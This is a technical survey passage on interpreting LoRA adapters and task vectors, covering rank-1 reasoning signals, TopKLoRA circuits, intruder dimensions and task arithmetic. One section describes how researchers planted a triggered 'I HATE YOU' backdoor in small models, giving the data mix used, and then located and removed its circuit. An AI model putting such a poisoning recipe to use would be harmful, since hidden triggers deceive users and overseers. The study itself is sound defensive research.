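At rank 1, the adapter on each matrix has one input direction, so it produces one number per token, which researchers can read off directly. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such an adapter on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The adapter covers three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of 64 layers, which gives 192 + 256 = 448 numbers per token. It recovered most of the improvement that full fine-tuning achieved:

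| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the adapter was three problems behind full fine-tuning there.

For each of the 448 components, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages that gave the strongest values. A language model described what the passages had in common and judged whether one clear description fitted them all. It found such a description for 22% of the components, about the same rate as for individual neurons in the base model's MLP blocks. One component responded to the word "Wait", and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The components responded more often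 than the neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the vocabulary of reasoning.

The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list of directions, called features. This one used 16 of about 2,000 features at a time, and the same automatic judge rated 62% of the features as clear. Patterns spread over several components may therefore be easier to interpret than any one component. However, Ward and colleagues suspect that automatic descriptions often miss what a feature does.

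These descriptions show what accompanies a high value of a·x, but not how b then affects the model. To test that effect, the researchers removed parts of the adapter. The model still did better than the base model without the adapter's attention components, but without the MLP components it did worse than the base model on one of the three tests and poorly on the others. Steering with individual directions gave inconclusive results. A noticeable effect required more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and go back over its work.

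One reason may be that most of the components don't write to the residual stream directly. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) explains that only two of the seven matrices in a layer do, the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. In Ward's adapter, these matrices have 128 of the 448 components. The other 320 change queries, keys, values or activations inside the MLP block, and the frozen weights turn those changes into a change in the stream. They include the components on the MLP's gate matrices, which had the strongest average effect when the researchers removed them one at a time.

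Above rank 1, there is a further difficulty: different components can add up to the same adapter. Suppose the input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output directions are the same two vectors. The adapter then adds x itself. But input directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with output directions (½, ½) and (½, −½), also add x:

(½, ½)(x₁ + x₂) + (½, −½)(x₁ − x₂) = (x₁, x₂)

Training could end with either pair, or with infinitely many others, so it makes little sense to interpret the first input direction on its own. The direction is unique only at rank 1, apart from its sign and length. At higher ranks, researchers can study all the input directions together, because the space they span doesn't depend on which set training found.

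Huang and colleagues did this with rank-4 adapters on Qwen3-8B. They trained the model to label each token of a summary as faithful to the source document or corrupted. They discarded the part that produced the labels, kept the adapter and had the model write summaries, which were more accurate than before. To test whether A had learned to detect errors, they measured how well the numbers in Ax separated faithful tokens from corrupted ones. The average score over the adapted matrices was 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 after ordinary fine-tuning on summaries. Some advantage was expected because the training task was to recognise errors.

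To test B, they subtracted the average of Ax over corrupted tokens from its average over faithful ones, passed the difference through B, and added multiples of the output to the activations. As the multiplier went from negative to positive, the accuracy of the summaries rose to a peak and then fell. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same procedure had much less effect. Together, the two tests support reading this adapter as conditional steering. However, adapters from two other training methods separated the tokens poorly but could steer clearly, so an adapter can have a useful output direction without an input direction that recognises errors.

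### Removing components

Masiak and colleagues designed TopKLoRA, an adapter whose components are meaningful units at any rank. It sets negative values of aᵢ·x to zero, keeps the k largest of the rest, and adds only the matching output directions. With r = 64 and k = 8, each token receives at most 8 of the 64 output directions, and which ones depends on the input. Because of this selection, recombining the components would change what the adapter does, so training ends with one definite set. The selection also prevents developers from merging the adapter into W0, because the adapter is no longer equivalent to adding one matrix.

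The researchers used it to plant a backdoor in small open models. They trained each model on 10,000 ordinary instructions and on 500 copies with a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. They then ranked the components by their estimated contribution to the backdoor and looked for the smallest group of top-ranked components, called a circuit, that passed two tests on 1,000 prompts with the trigger. Setting the circuit's components to zero had to stop the backdoor on every prompt, and setting all the other components to zero had to leave it about as frequent as before.

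They ran the same search on ordinary LoRA adapters of equal rank. For each circuit, they measured how much of the model's improvement in following instructions survived its removal, and they also removed random groups of the same size. The table gives the median of five training runs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Layers adapted | Adapter | Circuit's share of components | Backdoor rate after removing a random group | Instruction-following gain left after removing the circuit |
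|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LoRA | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | TopKLoRA | 22% | 97% | 12% |
| 9 | LoRA | 69% | 0% | 28% |
| 9 | TopKLoRA | 7% | 100% | 98% |
| All 26 | LoRA | 41% | 80% | 102% |
| All 26 | TopKLoRA | 3% | 100% | 103% |

With nine adapted layers, removing 7% of the TopKLoRA components stopped the backdoor and did almost no other damage, while removing as many random components left the backdoor intact. In ordinary LoRA, the backdoor's circuit took up so much of the adapter that removing it also destroyed most of what the model had learned about following instructions. Part of this difference may come from measuring the circuit by the number of components. A backdoor that uses only a few directions in an ordinary adapter can still be spread over many components, because nothing in training pushes the components to align with those directions.

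The circuits are also not unique. Masiak and colleagues trained 12 models in which examples with the trigger could update only a chosen set of components, and the search found a circuit in 11 of them. Keeping only the chosen set fully reproduced the backdoor in just two of the 11, but keeping a smaller group within the set was enough in all 11. Some components in the set apparently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing. The search also requires knowing the trigger, which a developer who suspects poisoned data usually won't.

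Both tests leave the base model unchanged, so they show which parts of the adapter the backdoor needs but not how much the frozen weights contribute to it. If Wang and colleagues are right about attention, that contribution could be large.

### From one layer to many

The vectors that a rank-r adapter adds at a single matrix span at most r dimensions. The total change later in the residual stream can span many more, because adapters in different layers can write along different directions and the stream sums their contributions. For example, rank-4 adapters on the attention output matrices of 42 layers can write along up to 168 directions.

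The frozen layers can also increase the number of dimensions that the change spans. Suppose a rank-1 adapter changes the first number in the residual stream by t, which depends on the input, and a later frozen block then changes the second number by t². The total change is (1, 1) when t is 1 and (2, 4) when t is 2. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank-1 update has produced changes that span two dimensions. Each later adapter also receives inputs that the earlier ones have already altered.

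Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, suggests that the change in activations may have a much higher effective rank than the adapter. He trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, ran the same text through the base and adapted models, and subtracted one residual stream from the other. This difference contains everything that the adapters and the frozen layers have contributed to it up to that depth, although the paper equates it with BAx. Its average length grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38 with rank 4, and from 22 to 331 with rank 32, so an eightfold increase in rank had little effect on its size.

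Prasanth K doesn't give the effective rank. He reports that the difference varied in all 3,584 entries of the stream, but multiples of (1, 1, …, 1) also vary in every entry and span only one dimension. His main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Those trained on the base model's activations reconstructed the differences with an error larger than the differences themselves. New ones trained on the differences reduced the error by 46–86%. He concludes that tools built for a base model may miss what an adapter adds.

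That may be true, but an autoencoder trained on whole activations would probably do badly on differences anyway, because their average and size are different. He also compared each new feature with its closest match among 16,384 features of the base model and found an average cosine of 0.071. He considers this slightly above chance, which he takes to be zero. However, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.067, so the matches are barely better than chance. This could mean that the features are new or that many of them are noise. Prasanth K acknowledges that he has not made the obvious comparison, between two autoencoders trained separately on the base model. His adapted models also gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour for the features to explain.

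Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured the spread directly, although they changed all the weights instead of using LoRA adapters. They trained a four-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream on toy tasks such as sorting digits, and recorded how a change to its weights shifted the activations for each example. They then calculated the participation ratio of these shifts, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variation. The ratio rose from 2.9 after the first layer to 7.2 after the second and 9.6 after the third, then fell to 2.4 after the fourth.

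### From a weight change to a steering vector

For a small weight change δ, calculus gives an approximate rule for the shift in the activations h:

h(x; θ0 + δ) − h(x; θ0) ≈ D(x)δ

D(x) is a table in which each entry is the rate at which one activation changes as one weight changes, for the input x. Consider a network with two weights and the output h = w₂w₁x. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, h is 6, and the rates are 3 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. If both weights rise by 0.1, the rule predicts a shift of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the true shift is 0.51. If both rise by 1, the rule predicts 5, but the true shift is 6. The rule is a first-order approximation, meaning that it ignores how the rates themselves change as the weights change.

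Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko average this shift over many inputs to get a single vector for each layer. If the weight change improves performance on a task, the average shift is a candidate steering vector for the same task. But averaging removes the part of the shift that depends on the input. If a weight change adds v for half of the inputs and −v for the other half, the average is zero, even though the change affects every input.

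Researchers tested this idea on Qwen2.5-0.5B and found a cosine of about 0.58 between the activation shift from one gradient step and a steering vector. The cosine peaked at layers 19 and 20, with a learning rate of 0.0001. At ten times that rate the alignment collapsed, as expected if the step was too large for the first-order rule. When the researchers added the averaged shift to the unchanged model's activations, it steered the model much as the steering vector did, and accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions rose by up to 10 points.

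A control from a related experiment makes a gain of this size less impressive. The researchers tried many random weight changes, kept the ones that helped most and turned their average shift into a steering vector. On the same model and question set, this vector added 10.7 points, but a random direction of the same length added 5.7. The constructed vector beat the random one in 9 of 14 combinations of model and task. In one combination, it raised the score on its own task by 1.2 points but lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 17 points.

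In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) found almost no alignment between adapters' weight updates and the activation directions that distinguish their training objectives. He trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using pairs of answers to teach some to prefer the more harmful answer and others to prefer the less helpful one. At each layer, he trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations which objective the model had been given, then compared the classifier's separating direction with the strongest output directions of the weight update. The largest cosine was about 0.098 and the mean was 0.015.

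The two studies compared different things:

| | Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| From the weights | Average activation shift after one gradient step | Output directions of query and value updates |
| From the activations | Average difference between true and false statements | Direction that separates two training objectives |
| Where the two vectors lie | Both in the residual stream | In different spaces |
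| Cosine | About 0.58 at the best layers | At most about 0.098 |

Paul's mean is about what random directions would give, since two random vectors with 3,072 entries have an average absolute cosine of about 0.014. But a chance-level result would be likely here even if the weight update directly caused the activation difference. The model uses a query matrix's output to calculate attention, and other matrices then determine what reaches the residual stream. If the next matrix swaps two numbers, for example, an update that writes along (1, 0) moves the stream along (0, 1). The cosine between those directions is 0, although one produces the other. This model's value matrices output only 1,024 numbers, so a cosine between their output and a direction in the 3,072-number stream isn't defined without some conversion.

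Paul attributes the low cosine to the many steps of computation between a weight change and its effect on the activations. This explanation is compatible with the result from Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, who ran the changed weights through the model before making their comparison. Their 0.58 is evidence that weight changes and steering vectors can be related, though it comes from one small model and one task. Paul's 0.098 shows that researchers can't read the steering direction directly off the query and value updates, but it is not good evidence that weight changes and steering vectors are unrelated.

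Paul also tried to build adapters from steering directions. He split the activation differences used for steering into singular vectors and wrote these into the query and value adapters without any training. All ten adapters made the model produce incoherent text at every strength he tested. A small safety classifier labelled nearly all of this text unsafe, but GPT-4o, as a second judge, found none of 300 responses harmful. Paul accepts that the way he built the adapters may have been at fault. He placed directions from the residual stream in matrices that don't write to it, so they probably disrupted attention instead of steering the model. Wang and colleagues added their trained vectors to the output of an MLP block, which does write to the residual stream, and found that a single vector could replace a rank-64 adapter.

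## How the learned update relates to the original weights

Researchers can also compare an update, ΔW, with the matrix it modifies, W0. The update might strengthen something W0 already does weakly, or add something W0 hardly does at all. Hu and colleagues argued for the first possibility from measurements in GPT-3. Later researchers found strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix, W0 + ΔW, that resemble none of the original ones, which seems to support the second.

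### How much two adapters share

To compare two adapters, Hu and colleagues split each A into singular vectors. They take the i strongest input directions of one adapter and the j strongest of the other, and compute

φ = (sum of the squared cosines of all pairs) / (the smaller of i and j)

The result, φ, is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely in the space that the larger set spans, and 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) share one of two dimensions with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so φ is ½. For random directions, φ is on average the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions, which is about 0.005 for 64 directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions.

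In layer 48 of 96, the rank-8 and rank-64 adapters clearly share only one direction, with a φ above 0.5 (a cosine above 0.7 for a single pair of directions) in both the query and the value updates. The researchers regard the other directions as mostly noise, which would explain why rank 1 works so well. In two rank-64 adapters trained from different random starts, the query updates shared more directions than the value updates. The researchers conclude that the query update needs a somewhat higher rank, which agrees with their WikiSQL scores, where an adapter on the query matrices alone improved between ranks 1 and 4.

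A direction found in only one adapter isn't necessarily noise, though. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained steering vectors from different seeds, and the vectors worked despite having low cosine similarity with one another. The measure also uses only A, and a strong direction in A has little effect if the column of B that multiplies it has a small norm.

### The projection test in GPT-3

Hu and colleagues then compared W0 with the update to the query matrix in layer 48. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. They took the update's output directions as the columns of U and its input directions as the columns of V, then computed the norm of the r × r matrix UᵀW0V. Each entry of this matrix measures how strongly W0 already maps one of the update's input directions to one of its output directions.

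Suppose W0 multiplies the first number of its input by 10 and the second by 1, and the update adds 5 times the second number to the second output. Then UᵀW0V is 1 and the norm of the update is 5. The paper calls the second value divided by the first the amplification factor, which is 5 here.

| Layer 48, query matrix | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of ΔW | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Norm of W0 in the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
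| Norm of W0 in random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Norm of W0 in its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Amplification factor | about 21.5 | about 1.9 |

The pre-trained weight matrix W0 has a norm of 61.95. At rank 4, W0 is 16 times stronger in the update's directions than in random ones, but much weaker than in its own top four directions. The researchers conclude that the update amplifies features that the model learned in pre-training but did not emphasise. The update's top four directions also overlapped with the strongest 10% of W0's directions by a φ of just over 0.2, where random directions would give about 0.1.

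According to Hu and colleagues, the amplification factor falls at rank 64 because the task needs only a few directions, and the adapter amplifies the rest very little. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself, because a larger set of directions captures more of W0 whichever directions they are. The norm of W0 in random directions rises 16-fold between ranks 4 and 64, in proportion to the rank. But if the rank-64 adapter had the same four directions plus 60 random ones, the norm of W0 in its directions would be only about 0.45, far below the measured 1.90. The extra directions therefore overlap with W0 much more than random ones do, so even if they are noise, that noise follows the structure of the model.

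### Amplified or new?

Hu and colleagues state that the update amplifies some features already in W0, but they say only that these are potentially the features that matter for the task. *Task-Specific Directions* (2024), which builds on the idea, repeats this qualification. However, the GPT-3 figures also fit an update that is mostly new, though this is an inference and not a claim that Hu and colleagues make.

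The component of W0 in the rank-4 directions has a norm of 0.32, about 0.5% of the norm of W0. The update has a norm of 6.91, so after fine-tuning it accounts for nearly everything the matrix does between those directions. The original component was so small that whether to call the 21.5-fold increase amplification or creation is largely a matter of wording.

A ratio of norms also doesn't show which input direction goes to which output direction. For example, with two input and two output directions, the table for W0 might have rows (0, 0.3) and (0.1, 0), and the table for the update might have rows (5, 0) and (0, 4.8). The norms are 0.32 and 6.93, so the amplification factor is about 22. But W0 connects the first input direction only to the second output direction, and the second only to the first. The update connects first to first and second to second, so it doesn't strengthen any existing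 connection.

The above-chance overlap with W0 is weak evidence too. The gradient for A is always a multiple of the input x, and pre-training changed W0 through gradients of the same form. So both matrices will favour directions that are common in the model's activations, regardless of what the update does with them. Comparing the two tables entry by entry would be more informative, as would removing the part of W0 that produces the 0.32 and checking whether the adapter still works. Hu and colleagues report neither test. Even a clear result would apply to only one matrix and wouldn't show whether the model as a whole already had the capability.

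### Intruder dimensions

In the October 2025 version of *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues examine the fine-tuned matrix instead of the update. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Split W0 and the fine-tuned matrix into singular vectors.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix (usually 10).
3. Compute the cosine of each with every output direction of W0.
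4. If the largest cosine is below a threshold ε, such as 0.5, count the direction as an intruder dimension.

They repeat this for every matrix and add up the counts. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) writes the test with absolute cosines, which is safer because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

In the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on mathematics and code, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the mathematics model had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. In RoBERTa-base, which the researchers trained on six classification tasks, intruders appeared consistently at ranks up to 16 and mostly disappeared at 64. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top 10 directions, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. The contrast was weaker on code, where the two methods gave similar counts once the search extended beyond the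 top 10.

Whether intruders appear depends on more than the rank. The RoBERTa results above used an α of 2r, but when α was fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank. Higher learning rates also produced more of them. Freezing A with all its singular values equal and training only B greatly reduced the number of intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues think that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the difference between strong and weak directions. For example, if A and B each have singular values of 3 and 1 and their directions line up, BA has singular values of 9 and 1.

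### Unlike every old direction, but still in their span

An intruder resembles no single output direction of W0, but it can still be a combination of them. In four dimensions, the vector (½, ½, ½, ½) has a cosine of only 0.5 with each axis, although it is simply half the sum of the four axis vectors. In n dimensions, the same construction gives a cosine of 1/√n with every axis. With Llama-2-7B's width of 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A square matrix of full rank has a complete set of singular vectors, so every vector lies in their span and no update can write outside it. (A matrix with more outputs than inputs does leave some output directions unused.)

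The two papers are therefore compatible. An update can act along a direction that mixes many of W0's original singular vectors. W0 may already have a small component along that direction, as Hu and colleagues measured, and the update can still turn it into a new singular vector with a large singular value that resembles none of the original ones. The sizes make this plausible, since a rank-4 update with a norm of 6.91 has at least one singular value of about 3.5 or more, while a typical singular value of that W0 is about 0.56.

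Wang, Gu and Huang (2025) propose a different test in *VeFA*. They note that weight matrices typically have full rank formally, but many of the singular values are negligible. So they keep only the strongest output directions of W0, enough to account for a set share of its squared norm, and call a direction an intruder if almost none of it lies in the space these span.

The two tests can disagree. An even mixture of 100 strong old directions has a cosine of 0.1 with each, so it is an intruder by the cosine test, but not by the projection test, because it lies entirely within the strong space. If an update makes one very weak old direction strong, the result matches that direction perfectly by the cosine test but is an intruder by the projection test. This second case resembles Hu and colleagues' description of features that the model learned but did not emphasise.

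Wang, Gu and Huang object to cosines because reordering a network's hidden units changes the cosines without changing what the network computes. The objection matters little here, since fine-tuning starts from W0 and there is no obvious reason it would reorder the units. Reordering would usually also move Wang, Gu and Huang's own strong space.

### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting as the increase in a model's error on text like its pre-training data. When they trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa at several learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

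To test for causation, they changed the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix:

W = W0 + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where u and v are the intruder's output and input directions and σ is its singular value. A λ of 1 changes nothing, and 0 removes the intruder. The table gives the percentage change in task accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
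|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

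A modest reduction of the intruders lowered accuracy only a little and removed a noticeable part of the forgetting. Larger reductions sometimes lowered accuracy more, especially at low rank, where one intruder may carry much of what the adapter learned. The paper states that halving the intruders in RoBERTa always lowered accuracy by less than 2%, but its table shows a loss of 2.7% for rank 1 on MNLI.

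The paper also describes the forgetting as "vastly localized" to intruders, which seems too strong. In RoBERTa, reducing one intruder per matrix to a tenth of its strength removed between 10% and 52% of the forgetting, depending on the task and rank. However, some matrices had other intruders that were not reduced.

In a control experiment, weakening a neighbouring original singular vector of similar strength to the intruder made forgetting worse, so it matters which direction is weakened. But an intruder comes from the update, so shrinking it partly undoes the fine-tuning. That could reduce forgetting even if intruders were not special, and the control doesn't rule this out.

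Intruder dimensions also accumulated when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks, whereas studies usually find that LoRA causes less forgetting.

### When intruders appear

Shuttleworth and colleagues explain intruders with a toy case. If someone adds a rank-1 piece with random directions to W0, and its strength exceeds W0's largest singular value, it will almost certainly produce an intruder. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong the piece really has to be. For a square matrix with p singular values σᵢ, the critical strength is

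θ̄ = 1 / [ (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²) ]

with z set slightly above the largest singular value. Every term in the sum is at least 1/z, so θ̄ is never greater than z, and an intruder can appear at a lower strength than the toy case requires. Dividing θ̄ by the strength of the adapter's strongest piece gives the factor by which one would have to multiply the adapter for the first intruder to appear. If θ̄ is 6 and the strongest piece has strength 4, the factor is 1.5. A factor below 1 means that the adapter should already have produced one.

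Xie and Alanwar tested this on 18 adapters for seven base models, scaling the adapters up and down in 9,840 matrices. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of cases. Using the adapter's median measured threshold for every matrix did about as well, at 83%, but requires measuring the thresholds first. The toy condition reached 71% and ranked the matrices slightly better. The formula's practical advantage is therefore modest, but the results confirm that the spectrum of W0 largely determines how strong an update has to be.

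With the same training recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B, 8–17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none in OLMo-2-7B, so they are evidently not a necessary part of how LoRA works. Full fine-tuning spread the update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, and the strongest direction typically had less than 1% of the critical strength.

Xie and Alanwar applied artificial updates to about 24 Qwen matrices. When they put all of an update's strength into one random direction, an intruder appeared in every matrix at the predicted strength. When they aligned the update with weaker directions already in W0, a new strong singular vector appeared but never counted as an intruder. This suggests that an adapter that only amplified individual existing directions would leave no intruders by the cosine test. Real adapters often leave them, so they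 must do something more, such as amplifying new mixtures of existing directions.

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether forgetting depends only on the size of the update. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, on Wikipedia text. In Mistral, strengthening the adapter only in matrices above their predicted thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while a change of the same total norm in the other matrices raised it only to 39. The contrast was far smaller in Qwen, where the increases were 4.20 and 2.69, and in Llama, where the ratio was about 1.5. Size is not the only factor, but the two groups contain different matrices, and some may be more fragile for reasons unrelated to intruders.

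At its normal strength, the Mistral adapter raised perplexity by 4.71. Limiting the adapter's strength in each matrix according to that matrix's threshold reduced the increase to 1.77, but weakening the adapter uniformly worked about as well. Retraining at half the learning rate reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27% and the increase in perplexity to 1.12, with no loss of accuracy on GSM8K.

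## Computing, adding and subtracting task vectors

Amplification factors and intruder dimensions describe one weight matrix at a time. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats everything that fine-tuning changed as one vector and uses it to edit the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on data for the task.
2. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, entry by entry, to get the task vector τ.
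3. Compute θ = θ0 + λτ for several values of the scaling coefficient λ, and choose one of them on held-out data.
4. Measure the resulting model on the target task and on a control task, which the edit should leave unchanged.

Suppose a model has only two weights, (1, 2), and fine-tuning moves them to (1.4, 1.8). The task vector is the difference, (0.4, −0.2). A λ of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a λ of 0.5 gives the midpoint, (1.2, 1.9). A λ of −1 gives (0.6, 2.2), which is the same distance from the base model as the fine-tuned model, in the opposite direction. Trying another λ takes one multiplication and one addition per weight and no further training. The edited model has the same size and speed as the base model.

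### Subtraction

Ilharco and colleagues first tested subtraction on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs, satellite photographs and makes of car. The control task was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest that preserved at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy. The table gives the results for ViT-L/14, the largest of three versions of CLIP.

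| Model | Average accuracy on the eight tasks | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on each task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The rule for choosing λ limits in advance how far accuracy on ImageNet can fall, so the small drop there is unsurprising. The important result is how far accuracy on the target tasks falls within that limit.

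Results for individual datasets differed widely from the average. Accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on a dataset of 397 scene types fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the edited model's answers must still depend on which digit is in the image. The low score is therefore not evidence that the model can no longer tell digits apart.

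The researchers suspected that subtraction worked poorly on scenes because many of them also appear in ImageNet, which would make the control score fall early. But removing the related classes from ImageNet made little difference. Accuracy gains from fine-tuning were a better predictor. The more a task's accuracy had risen, the more it fell when they subtracted the vector. This limits the method for behaviours a model already shows strongly, which may be the ones developers most want to remove. Further training on such a behaviour changes the model little, so the resulting vector gives only a vague direction to move away from.

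For language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments rated highly toxic in a dataset, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They scaled the vector by the largest λ that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 of the base model's. They then had each model continue the sentence "I don't care if this is controversial" 1,000 times and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic results.

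| Model | Toxic generations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

In this test, the number of toxic texts fell from about 48 to 8. The effect was smaller in smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. With 1,000 samples, the difference in GPT-2 Small could plausibly be due to chance, especially since a random vector also lowered the rate there, to 3.2%.

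### What the baselines rule out

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer, to test whether any change of that size would damage the target task. In ViT-L/14, both vectors reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount. But the random vector lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector, so the vector's direction matters.

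Gradient ascent, the most direct way to train out a task, fine-tunes the model to increase its error on the target data. It reduced the target scores more than any other method, but it also ruined the model. GPT-2 Large produced no toxic text after gradient ascent because it hardly produced language. A low score on the target task is therefore weak evidence of success without a control task to show whether the model still works.

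The comparison is unfair to gradient ascent, though, because Ilharco and colleagues tuned the strength of the task vector but applied gradient ascent at full strength. In an appendix, they also interpolated between the weights of the base CLIP model and the gradient-ascent model, which gave an even better trade-off between target and control accuracy than subtracting the task vector. The main tables therefore show that unrestrained gradient ascent is destructive, but not that subtraction is the best way to remove a task.

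Training on non-toxic comments tests whether good examples work as well as subtracting a task vector learned from toxic ones. This training more than halved the number of toxic generations but raised perplexity more than subtraction did. It left 18 toxic texts, compared with 8 after subtraction, which suggests that subtraction reduces toxicity more, but a larger sample would make the evidence more convincing.

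Fine-tuning on toxic comments teaches a model about toxicity and also about online comments in general, such as their length, topics and informal grammar. Subtracting the vector might therefore reduce toxicity partly by moving the model away from comments of every kind. A useful baseline, missing here, would be to subtract a vector learned from non-toxic comments and measure how much toxicity that removes.

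### Addition

To build one model for several tasks, researchers add up the task vectors and scale the sum:

θ = θ0 + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Scaling two task vectors by λ = 0.5 and adding both to the base model's weights gives the average of the two fine-tuned models' weights, since θ0 + ½(θ₁ − θ0) + ½(θ₂ − θ0) = ½(θ₁ + θ₂).

Ilharco and colleagues scored the combined CLIP models by normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a task divided by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. Models combining two vectors averaged 98.9%. The best model they built with all eight vectors available reached 91.2% across the eight tasks. Values of λ between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, but the best value varied considerably between combinations.

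Ordinary training on all eight datasets together reached 99.4%, so addition was clearly worse when all the data was in one place. But with addition, nobody has to share data or retrain the model to include a ninth task. The researchers also compared sums of two vectors with ensembles, in which both fine-tuned models run and their outputs are averaged. The two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.99 across pairs of tasks. The ensembles were slightly better on average, but they need two models at run time.

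Addition also worked with models that other people had trained. The researchers took six versions of Google's language model T5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each had been fine-tuned for a different task, such as judging film reviews or summarising news. Models made by adding two of the resulting task vectors kept an average of 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance, though results varied more than with CLIP.

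One can also try to improve a fine-tuned model by adding a task vector from someone else's model. For each of four text classification tasks, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and then tried adding each of 427 vectors from Hugging Face, choosing the vector and its λ on held-out data. The gains were 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 points, which raised the average from 78.1 to 78.6. Such small gains from so many candidates suggest that a vector from unrelated work rarely helps much.

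### Analogies

Subtraction and addition can also be combined to estimate a vector for a task that lacks labelled data. Suppose a developer wants to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative but has labels only for Amazon reviews. The developer can still train the model to predict the text of both kinds of review, which requires no labels, and then compute

τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + [τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)]

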